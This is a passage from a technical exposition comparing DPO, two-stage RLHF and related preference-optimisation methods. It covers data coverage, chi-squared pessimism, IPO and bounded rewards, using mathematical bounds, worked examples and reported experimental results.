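Here $\pi_{\theta^\star}$ is the best log-linear policy and $c$ is a constant. More comparisons do not reduce the $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ term in the two-stage bound. Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can avoid this term by reducing $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as long as the KL divergence stays bounded.

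But they also assume that the best penalised policy is log-linear, so the policy class contains it. DPO wins by definition under this combination of assumptions. The combination also makes the KL divergence zero, so a smaller $\beta$ cannot reduce it.

If both $\pi^\star$ and the reference policy are log-linear, the formula for $\pi^\star$ implies that the true reward is also linear in the policy's features, up to a constant for each prompt. The reward model can then fail to represent it only if the model lacks some of those features or the limit on its parameters is too tight.

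Without the assumption, the bound can fail. In the first example, with two good responses and one bad one, the policy class excludes $\pi^\star$. The best policy in the class has a penalised gap of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^\star}\,\|\,\pi^\star)$, which is 0.07 at $\beta = 0.1$ and goes to zero as $\beta$ falls. Even with unlimited data, DPO instead returns the reference policy, whose gap is 0.29 at $\beta = 0.1$ and rises towards 1/3 as $\beta$ falls.

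Reducing $\beta$ can also violate the assumption that the policy class contains the best policy. The best policy's parameters grow roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$, but Nika and colleagues put a fixed limit on parameter size. A small enough $\beta$ therefore puts the best policy outside the class, unless the best policy is the same as the reference policy.

### When the Bradley-Terry model is false

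In the cases so far, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and only the reward or policy class is wrong. More flexible networks do not help when the Bradley-Terry model itself is wrong, as with the circular preferences that Zeng and colleagues describe (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three). If the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting reward gives all three responses the same score, so both routes return the reference policy.

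If comparisons of A with B are ten times as common as those of each other pair, the best-fitting reward puts A about 0.59 above B, with C halfway between. This ranks A above C and C above B, although most people prefer C to A and B to C. A reward model with a separate score for every response and DPO with an unrestricted policy both make this error, because they fit the same scores with the same loss. In both cases, the ranking depends on how often each pair is compared.

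In a less serious failure, each response has a true score, but the probability of preferring one response to another follows a curve other than the logistic function. Shi and colleagues say their results extend to such models, including the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution. They also suggest using IPO with on-policy responses. This method fits differences in implicit reward to differences in win rates, so it does not need the logistic curve. However, IPO still gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences either.

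## What the comparisons must cover

Even with the right reward class and the right policy class, a learner can fail if the comparisons leave out responses that the trained policy later gives. Some theorists argue that DPO needs comparisons that cover nearly every possible response, while two-stage RLHF needs less coverage. Gopalan and colleagues' example shows that DPO can fail even on data that include every response if its policy class is too small, so the guarantees in this debate assume a large enough class.

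### Three kinds of coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove the best-known separation of this kind. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and they ask how many times more often another policy would give the same response. For one prompt, the coefficient for global coverage is

$$C_{\text{glo}} = \max_{\pi,\,y}\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{1}{\min_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

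The second form holds because the maximum runs over every policy, including one that always gives the rarest response. Coverage within a KL ball considers only the policies within a distance $\kappa$ of the reference policy:

$$C_\kappa = \max_{\pi:\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\kappa}\;\max_y\;\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Single-policy coverage considers one policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it by the average ratio,

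$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which is the square of the coefficient $C(\pi)$ introduced at the start.

Adding a fourth response, D, to the example of the student's email shows how far these can differ. D insults the professor and has a true reward of 0. The reference policy still gives A, B and C about 64%, 32% and 4% of the time, and it gives D either never or once in a million times. Even at the higher rate, a set of 10,000 comparisons has a 98% chance of not containing D.

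| Coefficient | D has reference probability 0 | D has reference probability 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | infinite | 1,000,000 |
| KL ball of radius 5.5 | 25 | 450,000 |
| KL ball of radius 0.5 | 8.7 | 51,000 |
| Single-policy coverage of the best policy ($\beta = 0.5$) | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Global coverage has to allow for a policy that always gives D. Single-policy coverage stays good because the best policy hardly ever gives D. Coverage over the KL ball falls in between, depending on whether the reference policy never gives D or gives it very rarely. A policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference can't give any response that the reference never gives. But the KL limit barely restricts rare responses, because a policy with a divergence of 0.5 could give D 5% of the time. A much smaller ball would exclude the best policy, which has a divergence of 0.45.

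Song and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that the ratio for a response can be as large as $\exp(\kappa/\pi(y))$, so an error on the data can grow exponentially when the policy changes. They therefore assume that $C_\kappa$ is reasonably small.

### Probability on unseen responses

Song and colleagues' negative result concerns the case in which the reference policy never gives one of the responses. They construct a policy that fits the comparisons well but puts probability on that response. In the email example, such a policy could look like this:

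| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Another policy that fits the comparisons | 22.6% | 45.2% | 22.6% | 9.5% |

The ratios among A, B and C are unchanged, so both policies have the same DPO loss. But the second policy has a penalised value of minus infinity, because its KL divergence from a reference policy that never gives D is infinite.

Earlier constructions relied on very large errors in the implicit reward, or on people whose preferences never vary. Song and colleagues keep the true rewards bounded and require the implicit reward to be nearly right on every response in the data (in the example, it is off by 0.05). They prove a similar result for IPO.

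The infinite loss comes from a probability of exactly zero, which language models do not normally assign to any text. If the reference policy gives D one time in a million, the second policy's penalised gap is 0.54, still nearly three times the reference policy's own gap of 0.19, so training would have done harm. However, the construction shows only that a bad policy fits the comparisons, not that DPO, which starts from the reference policy, would find it.

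For two-stage RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The policy stage multiplies reference probabilities by an exponential of the score, so a response with probability zero keeps probability zero. The KL divergence of the resulting policy is at most $2R'/\beta$. With $\epsilon$ for the mean squared error of the learned or implicit reward on the reference policy's responses, and constants left out, the bounds on the penalised gap are

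$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}, \qquad\qquad \text{two-stage RLHF: } C_{\kappa}\sqrt{\epsilon} \;\text{ with }\; \kappa = \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Since $\epsilon$ is proportional to $1/n$, the number of comparisons needed for a given gap grows with the square of the coefficient. In the example, $R' = 1.39$ and $\beta = 0.5$ give a radius of 5.5. When the reference policy never gives D, the coefficient is infinite for DPO and 25 for two-stage RLHF. When the reference policy rarely gives D, the coefficient is 1,000,000 for DPO and 450,000 for two-stage RLHF, a difference of only a factor of about 2.2.

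### What makes the difference

Song and colleagues concede that two-stage RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could give D an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores. But they make no similar assumption about DPO's implicit reward, and their comparison depends on this difference.

A bounded score limits the KL divergence, and it also prevents the policy stage from multiplying the probability of any response by more than $e^{2R'/\beta}$, which is 256 in the example. If D starts at one in a million, it cannot rise above 0.03%. The same limit would apply to DPO if its policy class contained only policies whose implicit rewards for any two responses differ by at most $2R'$, whether or not the responses appear in the data. The limit is useful only while the penalty is fairly strong. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor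 is about $10^{12}$ and no longer restricts D.

In the theorem, the advantage comes from the bound on the reward. A developer can easily impose that bound on a separate reward model by clipping its score on any text. Song and colleagues see no natural way to put such a bound on a class of policies.

The second difference is that two-stage RLHF applies the penalty to on-policy responses, whereas DPO's loss includes the reference policy's probabilities only for responses in the dataset, so the penalty never applies to D.

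Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), Song and colleagues' own method, corrects this without a reward model. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added penalty. Each training step takes a batch of comparisons for the first term and samples responses from the current policy for the second. Nobody labels or scores these responses, because the penalty requires only their probabilities under the two policies. If the policy gives D 9.5% of the time, D soon appears among the samples and the penalty pushes its probability down.

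When a hard limit of $2R'/\beta$ on the KL divergence replaces $\lambda$, HyPO has the same guarantee as two-stage RLHF, with the same coefficient $C_\kappa$. HyPO uses on-policy responses but no reward model or fresh labels, so the guarantee implies that the separation comes from the penalty on on-policy responses, not from the reward model.

The experiments give some support to this. Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models on 92,900 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the results, and the table gives averages over three random seeds.

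| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

For the smaller model, the gain of 4 points is less than twice the variation between seeds (about 2.5 points), but the result for the larger model is clearer. HyPO also drifted less from the reference policy than DPO did over five passes through the data. Both methods used $\beta = 0.05$. A larger $\beta$ might also have kept DPO closer to the reference policy, so the table does not show that HyPO is better than DPO at DPO's best setting.

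In a second test, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. HyPO also penalised long responses in this test, so the gain may not come from the KL term alone. Sampling increased training time from 3 hours to 18.

HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below those an earlier paper reports for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that coverage may not explain all of the benefit of two-stage RLHF, and that a learned reward may generalise better to new responses.

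### A penalty that grows with the uncertainty

A sampled KL penalty keeps the policy away from impossible responses, but it may be too weak for rare ones. Huang and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the learned reward, and let $\epsilon$ again be its mean square on the reference policy's responses. The average error on a different policy's responses then satisfies

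$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\epsilon}.$$

The coefficient $C^\pi$ therefore limits how much larger the learned reward's error can be for the new policy than for the data. If $C^\pi = 10{,}000$, the error may be 100 times as large. But the policy's KL divergence is at most $\ln C^\pi \approx 9.2$, so the KL penalty grows far too slowly to offset the possible error.

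Suppose the penalty is $\beta C^\pi$ instead. The possible overestimate minus the penalty is then

$$\sqrt{C^\pi\epsilon} - \beta C^\pi \le \frac{\epsilon}{4\beta},$$

however large $C^\pi$ becomes. A policy can no longer look good merely because its responses are rare and the learned reward overestimates them. Apart from constants, $C^\pi$ is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance that squares the probability ratios.

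Chi-squared Preference Optimization, or χPO, puts this penalty into a direct method. The derivation follows that of DPO. If the penalty is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(z)]$ with $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy satisfies $r = \beta f'(z)$ plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels in comparisons. For the KL divergence, $f'(z)$ is $\log z$ up to a constant, and for the chi-squared divergence it is $z$. Huang and colleagues add the two penalties together, so the implicit reward becomes

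$$s(x,y) = \beta\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

The method keeps the KL term because the chi-squared penalty alone can make the best policy give a response zero probability, and the formula then fails. It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in the loss, but is otherwise the same as DPO.

The new term has little effect on common responses but dominates for rare ones. Giving a response 100 times its reference probability requires an implicit reward of $4.6\beta$ in DPO and $104.6\beta$ in χPO. With a reward range of 1.39 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about a million under the KL penalty, but only by up to about 15 under the combined penalty.

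This caution is a disadvantage when the rare response is the best one. In the original three-response example at $\beta = 0.1$, with perfect knowledge of the preferences, a policy trained with DPO would produce C 99% of the time, but one trained with χPO would produce it only about 31% of the time. To raise the χPO figure, a developer has to lower $\beta$, which is safe only with more comparisons.

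For the unpenalised gap to any chosen policy $\pi'$, Huang and colleagues prove a bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'}\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

leaving out factors that depend on the reward range. The class must contain the best policy under the combined penalty, the implicit rewards must be bounded, and the compared responses must come from the reference policy. The best choice of $\beta$ also depends on $C^{\pi'}$. With a standard choice that ignores it, the coefficient moves outside the square root.

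By contrast, *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for DPO that depends on the largest coefficient of any policy in the class. In the email example with a rare D, the largest coefficient is a million if the class is unrestricted, while the best policy's coefficient is 2.4. Both results are upper bounds, so their ratio does not show how many comparisons χPO would save in practice.

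### The same failure with a reward model

Huang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the KL penalty with a problem whose reference policy depends on the number of comparisons $n$. A safe response has reward 1/2 and reference probability 1/2. Two rare responses each have probability $1/(2n)$, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. A common bad response has reward 0 and the remaining probability. The learner knows all this except which rare response is the good one.

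With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears. Both possible rewards then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The table gives the resulting policies at $\beta = 0.05$.

| Method, with the same wrong reward | Safe response | Rare bad response | Loss of reward relative to always giving the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4% | 96% | 0.48 |
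| Two-stage RLHF with a KL penalty | 4% | 96% | 0.48 |
| χPO | 99% | 0.5% | 0.003 |

The learner can't be expected to find the good rare response, but DPO also replaces the safe response, which is in half the data, with one that isn't in the data at all. A larger $\beta$ helps in this example, though even the best value leaves DPO with a loss of about 0.03. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no value of $\beta$ works.

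In this example, two-stage RLHF returns the same policy as DPO because the reward and policy classes match. The scores all lie between 0 and 1, so Song and colleagues' assumption of a bounded reward holds but doesn't help. The example supports their conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for two-stage RLHF with a KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues show that a chi-squared penalty also gives strong guarantees when used in the policy stage of two-stage RLHF, without the assumption that implicit rewards are bounded. The guarantees here depend on the choice of penalty rather than on whether the method uses a reward model.

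In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same summarisation task, χPO's advantage was mainly robustness. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
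| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapses when the penalty is weak, but DPO and χPO perform about equally well in the first row, which uses a standard setting for DPO. The same $\beta$ also gives χPO a stronger penalty than DPO. A developer who tunes DPO carefully would therefore lose little on this task by using it instead of χPO, though tuning requires a reliable way to judge the results.

### Pessimism

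The chi-squared penalty is one form of pessimism, the principle that a learner with incomplete data should judge each policy by its lowest plausible value given the data. In the earlier labelling example, treating C's nine wins out of ten against A as its true win rate raised C's probability from 25% to 63%. But the true win rate could plausibly be as low as 61% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A pessimistic learner would use 61% and give C a probability of only 5%. That probability is too low, but it reduces the penalised gap from 0.16 to 0.07.

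Researchers first developed this idea for methods with a reward model. A 2023 paper by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analyses rewards that are linear in known features. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, ordinary PPO and DPO both need good coverage of every policy in this setting, even though PPO uses a reward model. They write that a pessimistic method, which optimises a learned reward minus an estimate of its uncertainty, needs good coverage only of the policy it is compared with.

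Uncertainty is difficult to measure in a large network. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) write in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that the usual estimates for linear models offer little guidance for language models. Another proposal adds a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of the reference policy's responses, the reverse of what XPO's exploration term does. Huang and colleagues prove that this variant, called DPO+SFT, can fail unless the policy class is convex, a condition that language models do not meet.

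χPO has a limitation of its own, because its guarantee requires the compared responses to come from the reference policy. Developers often use responses from other models instead. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute.

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, avoids this requirement by splitting the comparisons into $L$ equal parts and training a policy on each. The training uses a slightly modified DPO loss that requires a smaller margin when a pair has few labels. Apart from a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, PEPO then gives each response the lowest of its $L$ probabilities and rescales the results. If three policies assign D probabilities of 9.5%, 2% and 0.1%, PEPO uses 0.1%.

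Barla and colleagues prove that the penalised gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'}\,|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{Y}|^2}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses and $C^{\pi'}$ now refers to the distribution that produced the data. The formula leaves out logarithms and the effect of the reward range. For a strong penalty, they also prove a faster rate proportional to $1/(\beta n)$. PEPO thus achieves single-policy coverage without a reward model and without knowing where the responses came from.

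The guarantee holds only in the tabular setting, where each response has its own free parameter and labels for one response give no information about another. With a thousand possible responses, the number of comparisons already includes a factor of a million, so the bound has no practical use for whole texts. Barla and colleagues describe the extension to general policy classes as an open question. The theorem also requires more policies than the experiments use. For one prompt with four responses and a 5% chance of failure, it requires 21 policies, while two or three were enough in the tests with large models.

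PEPO also requires extra computation to generate responses. To sample from it exactly, a developer draws a complete response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, so prompts on which the policies disagree need many attempts. In most of their experiments, Barla and colleagues use a faster version that combines the policies token by token.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback with the token-level version of PEPO achieved a win rate of 76.1% against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Each figure is from the method's best number of training passes. DPO improved for a few passes and then fell sharply, while PEPO levelled off. But PEPO generates with several policies at once, which may help for reasons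 other than pessimism. PEPO may also give less protection when all its policies make the same mistake about an unseen response, which could happen because they start from the same network.

If preferences can be circular, even a pessimistic method needs data that cover more than the policy it aims to learn. A natural goal in this case is the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival is highest. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of this policy alone is not enough for any method, with or without a reward model, however many comparisons it has. The data must also cover the policy's rivals, because the learner has to know how the policy fares against them. χPO can be adapted to this setting, but its guarantee then requires broader coverage.

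### Why preferred responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two responses in a pair, so both can become less likely during training, and they often do. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, and whether this is harmful depends on which of those responses become more likely.

Developers would sometimes want training to make a response more likely even though the comparisons never include it. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, the reference policy produces each a third of the time, and the data compare only the first two. If the reward is linear in features that the responses share, a learner can infer from those comparisons that the third response is the best, so the comparisons cover it through its features. With $\beta = 5$, the third response rises to 64%, while the first falls to 11% and the second,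 which people usually prefer in the data, falls to 26%. Song and colleagues describe this case, but the reward weights printed in their paper are in reverse order and would make the third response the worst.

Song and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, where the 10,000 comparisons covered only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data, so the fall is not unique to direct methods. When they removed the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses even though it had no information about them.

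In the four-response problem, DPO is clearly harmful because it lowers the probability of the safe response from 50% to 4%, even though that response is usually preferred in the data. This happens because DPO wrongly assigns a high reward to a response that never appears in the data. Two-stage RLHF with the same wrong reward has the same effect. χPO raises the safe response's probability to 99%, so pessimism can prevent a drop that the data don't justify.

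Viano and colleagues point out that a preferred response may be good, or may only be the better of two bad ones. A preference label alone does not distinguish these cases, but the policy should learn from both responses if both are good and give both less often if both are bad. Viano and colleagues propose adding ratings of how much better the preferred response is, which helps to distinguish a clear win from a narrow one. But the difference can be equally small between two excellent responses and between two terrible ones, so telling those cases apart would also require rating each response on its own.

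## What bounded rewards do to the number of comparisons needed

The guarantees in the last section assume a bounded reward range, $R_{\max}$, but most of the formulas left out how that range affects the number of comparisons needed. A wide range can require vastly more comparisons, because labels comparing a very good response with a very bad one carry little information about how far apart the two are.

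### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose labelers compare the same two responses $n$ times, and the true reward difference is $R$. The better response's share of wins has a variance of $\sigma(R)(1-\sigma(R))/n$, and $\sigma(R)(1-\sigma(R))$ is also the slope $\sigma'(R)$ of the logistic function. Converting an error in the share of wins into an error in $R$ means dividing by the slope, so the variance of the estimated difference is about

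$$\frac{\sigma'(R)/n}{\sigma'(R)^2} = \frac{1}{n\,\sigma'(R)} = \frac{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}}{n}.$$

The numerator is about 5 at $R=1$, 150 at $R=5$ and 22,000 at $R=10$. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes about 20, 600 and 88,000 comparisons, respectively. At $R=10$, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Until it wins one, a difference of 20 fits the data at least as well as the true difference of 10.

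The order of the two responses is much easier to learn. At $R=10$, a single label is right 99.995% of the time. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind. A policy's accuracy, meaning how often its implicit reward picks the response that people prefer, falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the DPO loss exceeds the lowest value any predictor could reach. The reward range does not appear in this bound. But they note that accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee better generated responses.

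Misjudging a large difference in reward often does little harm. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a prompt has two responses, which the reference policy gives equally often and whose rewards differ by 10. A learner that estimates the difference as 5 gives the worse response 0.7% of the time instead of almost never, and the penalised gap is only 0.03.

A learner needs far more comparisons when it has to infer a small reward difference from two large ones. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and a bad one has a reward of 0. If labelers compare the good responses directly, about 20 comparisons estimate the difference between them with a standard error of 0.5. If labelers compare each good response only with the bad one, the same precision takes about 120,000 comparisons of each pair.

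### The factor in both sets of bounds

Worst-case bounds have to cover such datasets, so they contain the inverse slope at the largest difference that the analysis allows. The two-stage bound of Nika and colleagues, which builds on the work of Zhu and colleagues, multiplies $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ by

$$\frac{1}{S_R} = 2+e^{2F}+e^{-2F},$$

where $F$ limits the size of the reward parameters and $2F$ is the largest reward difference that this limit permits. For χPO, the direct method with a chi-squared penalty, Huang and colleagues have a factor of $V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is a bound on the policy's implicit rewards. The exponential is about the inverse slope at $2R_{\max}$, which is where χPO clips the differences in its loss.

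A factor that multiplies the gap is squared in the number of comparisons needed. The table leaves out $V_{\max}$ and sets $2F$ equal to the reward range.

| Reward range | Inverse slope | Factor in comparisons, two-stage bound | Factor in comparisons, χPO bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 26 | 55 |
| 5 | 150 | 23,000 | 490 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 490 million | $2\times 10^{17}$ |

The numbers for χPO are larger because the analyses put their limits in different places, so they don't show that direct methods need more comparisons. Both columns also overstate the number needed. The calculation for a single pair contains the inverse slope once, while these bounds contain its square, essentially because they combine the flattest slope, which occurs in lopsided comparisons with very little noise, with the noise of an evenly matched comparison.

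Nika and colleagues' bound for DPO has no such factor, but it assumes a limit on the policy's parameters, which also keeps the slope away from zero. In their linear model with shared features, the two methods compute the same estimate when neither limit binds, so skipping the reward model can't explain the missing factor.

### Bounding a reward model and bounding a policy

The range $R_{\max}$ describes people's preferences, so assuming that it is finite favours neither learning a reward model nor learning a policy directly. The analyses also need a bound on the scores that the learner fits. Clipping provides this bound for a reward model, but for a policy it does not bound the scores of unseen responses.

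Huang and colleagues therefore add a condition. With $s_\pi$ for the implicit reward, every policy in the class must satisfy

$$|s_\pi(x,y)-s_\pi(x,y')| \le V_{\max}$$

for every prompt and every two responses, including responses that never appear in the data. This is a strong requirement for a language model, whose log-probabilities add up over tokens. With DPO's implicit reward, $\beta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 5$, the log ratios of two responses may differ by at most 50. A 500-token response reaches that limit if training raises the probability of each token by about 10% and leaves the other response unchanged.

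In principle, a learner can meet this condition without losing its target, because the best policy under Huang and colleagues' penalty has implicit reward differences of at most $2R_{\max}$. The learner could therefore discard every policy that exceeds this bound. Barla and colleagues restrict their direct method to such policies in their theoretical analysis, and they limit the reward model in their description of two-stage RLHF to scores between 0 and $R_{\max}$. With a neural network, the developer can't easily identify the policies that satisfy the bound. Huang and colleagues' clipping is a partial substitute. It flattens the loss once the implicit reward difference on a training pair passes $2R_{\max}$, so the loss stops pushing the two responses apart, but it doesn't control the policy's probabilities on other responses.

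Huang and colleagues' version with an explicit reward model does not need this condition, which gives it a limited theoretical advantage. Making a policy class's $V_{\max}$ ten times as large raises the bound on the number of comparisons by a factor of 100, whereas the bound grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$.

### When a preference looks certain

If rewards are unbounded, the penalty can fail to constrain the policy. When people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite reward difference $R$. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, so an infinite $R$ removes the worse response however strong the penalty is. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits Azar and colleagues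 with raising this concern and with observing that removing the learned reward also removes an important source of regularisation.

A small sample can make a preference look certain when it isn't. In the example of the student's email, the apology with a new date (C) beats the curt answer (A) 80% of the time. If labelers compare them ten times, there is an 11% chance that C wins every time. The best-fitting policy then always gives C, whether $\beta$ is 0.5 or 50. At $\beta = 0.5$, its penalised gap is 0.69, compared with 0.19 for the reference policy. With only one comparison of A and C, there is a 20% chance that A wins, and the best-fitting policy then never gives C.

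*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives the derivative of the DPO loss as $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in log ratios. This derivative never reaches zero, so only early stopping or some other limit keeps the fitted difference finite.

A reward model trained on the same ten wins has the same problem if nothing limits it. Its loss also falls as the fitted reward difference between C and A grows, and the policy stage then returns a policy that always gives C. If the developer caps this difference at 3, the policy gives C 89% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 14% at $\beta = 2$, so a stronger penalty again keeps the policy near the reference. DPO gives the same result if its implicit reward difference has the same cap. A regularised reward model therefore avoids the problem because of the regularisation, which a direct method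 can also use.

### IPO

Azar and colleagues' own remedy is IPO, which Tang and colleagues used in their experiments. It starts from a family of objectives that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed distribution of competing responses and $\Psi$ is an increasing function. Setting $\Psi$ to the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, gives the usual objective, because under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds equal the reward difference. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% then increases $\Psi$ by 2.3, while raising it from 50% to 80% increases $\Psi$ by only 1.4. IPO uses $\Psi(q) = q$, so the same improvements increase $\Psi$ by 0.009 and 0.3, respectively.

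The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, even when a preference is certain. The corresponding loss is

$$\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)-\tfrac12\big)^2.$$

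The IPO loss penalises margins that are too wide as well as too narrow. If one response wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with another, the best fit for that pair is an implicit reward difference of $p-\tfrac12$. Suppose the true win rate is 80%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.3, but the response happens to win all ten sampled comparisons. IPO would then fit a difference of 0.5, while DPO would fit an infinite one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback* mentions a small synthetic test in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid doing so.

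IPO also avoids the exponential factor for its own objective, because the standard error of a win rate is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for any reward range. But it maximises the win rate against $\mu$, which may barely differ between responses with different rewards. The responses with rewards of 10 and 9 beat a response with a reward of 0 in 99.995% and 99.988% of comparisons. If $\mu$ gives only responses with a reward of 0, IPO hardly distinguishes the two good ones.

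Like DPO, IPO constrains only the margin within a pair, so both responses can still become less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on Anthropic's dataset with either DPO or IPO significantly lowered scores on the unrelated benchmarks HellaSwag, GSM8K and MATH. A method that also penalizes moving away from the reference model did not lower the scores, so bounded targets for pairs are evidently not enough to keep the whole policy near its starting point.

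### An opponent that improves during training

The comparison with a weak opponent also explains how an online method can avoid the exponential factor. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SE-POPO and proves a bound that grows only as a power of the reward range. Chen and colleagues present it as the first such bound for online RLHF, answering a question Xie and colleagues raised in their work on XPO.

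Many online methods draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. As the current policy improves, it wins nearly every comparison, and the labels stop showing how it could improve further. SE-POPO replaces the opponent at intervals:

1. Use the reference policy as the opponent.
2. For $T$ rounds, draw one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, collect a fresh label, and refit the policy.
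3. Make the resulting policy the new opponent and repeat, for about $R_{\max}$ intervals in total.

The refitting step uses the DPO loss with a bonus for policies whose implicit rewards give a high win rate against the opponent. XPO's bonus is for a high estimated reward instead. Because their bonus targets the win rate, Chen and colleagues can bound the average shortfall in win rate by the sum of two terms. The first is of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, with no factor for the reward range, and the second comes from the penalty and vanishes as $\beta$ shrinks.

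They then convert this into a shortfall in reward. Let $y^\star$ be the best response, $y$ the policy's response and $y'$ the opponent's. If the reward of $y$ exceeds that of $y'$ by no more than 1, then

$$r^\star(y^\star)-r^\star(y)\;\le\;20\,R_{\max}\big[P(y^\star\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big].$$

If the policy's reward exceeds the opponent's by more than 1, the inequality may fail, but the policy is then a much better opponent for the next interval. Rewards span only $R_{\max}$, so roughly $R_{\max}$ such improvements are possible. In the example with rewards of 10, 9 and 0, a policy that gives the second-best response has a win rate against the bad response only 0.00008 lower than the best response would have. If the opponent also gives the second-best response, the policy wins half the time, while the best response would win 73% of the time, a difference that is easy to detect from the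 labels.

For an unpenalised gap of $\varepsilon$, SE-POPO needs about

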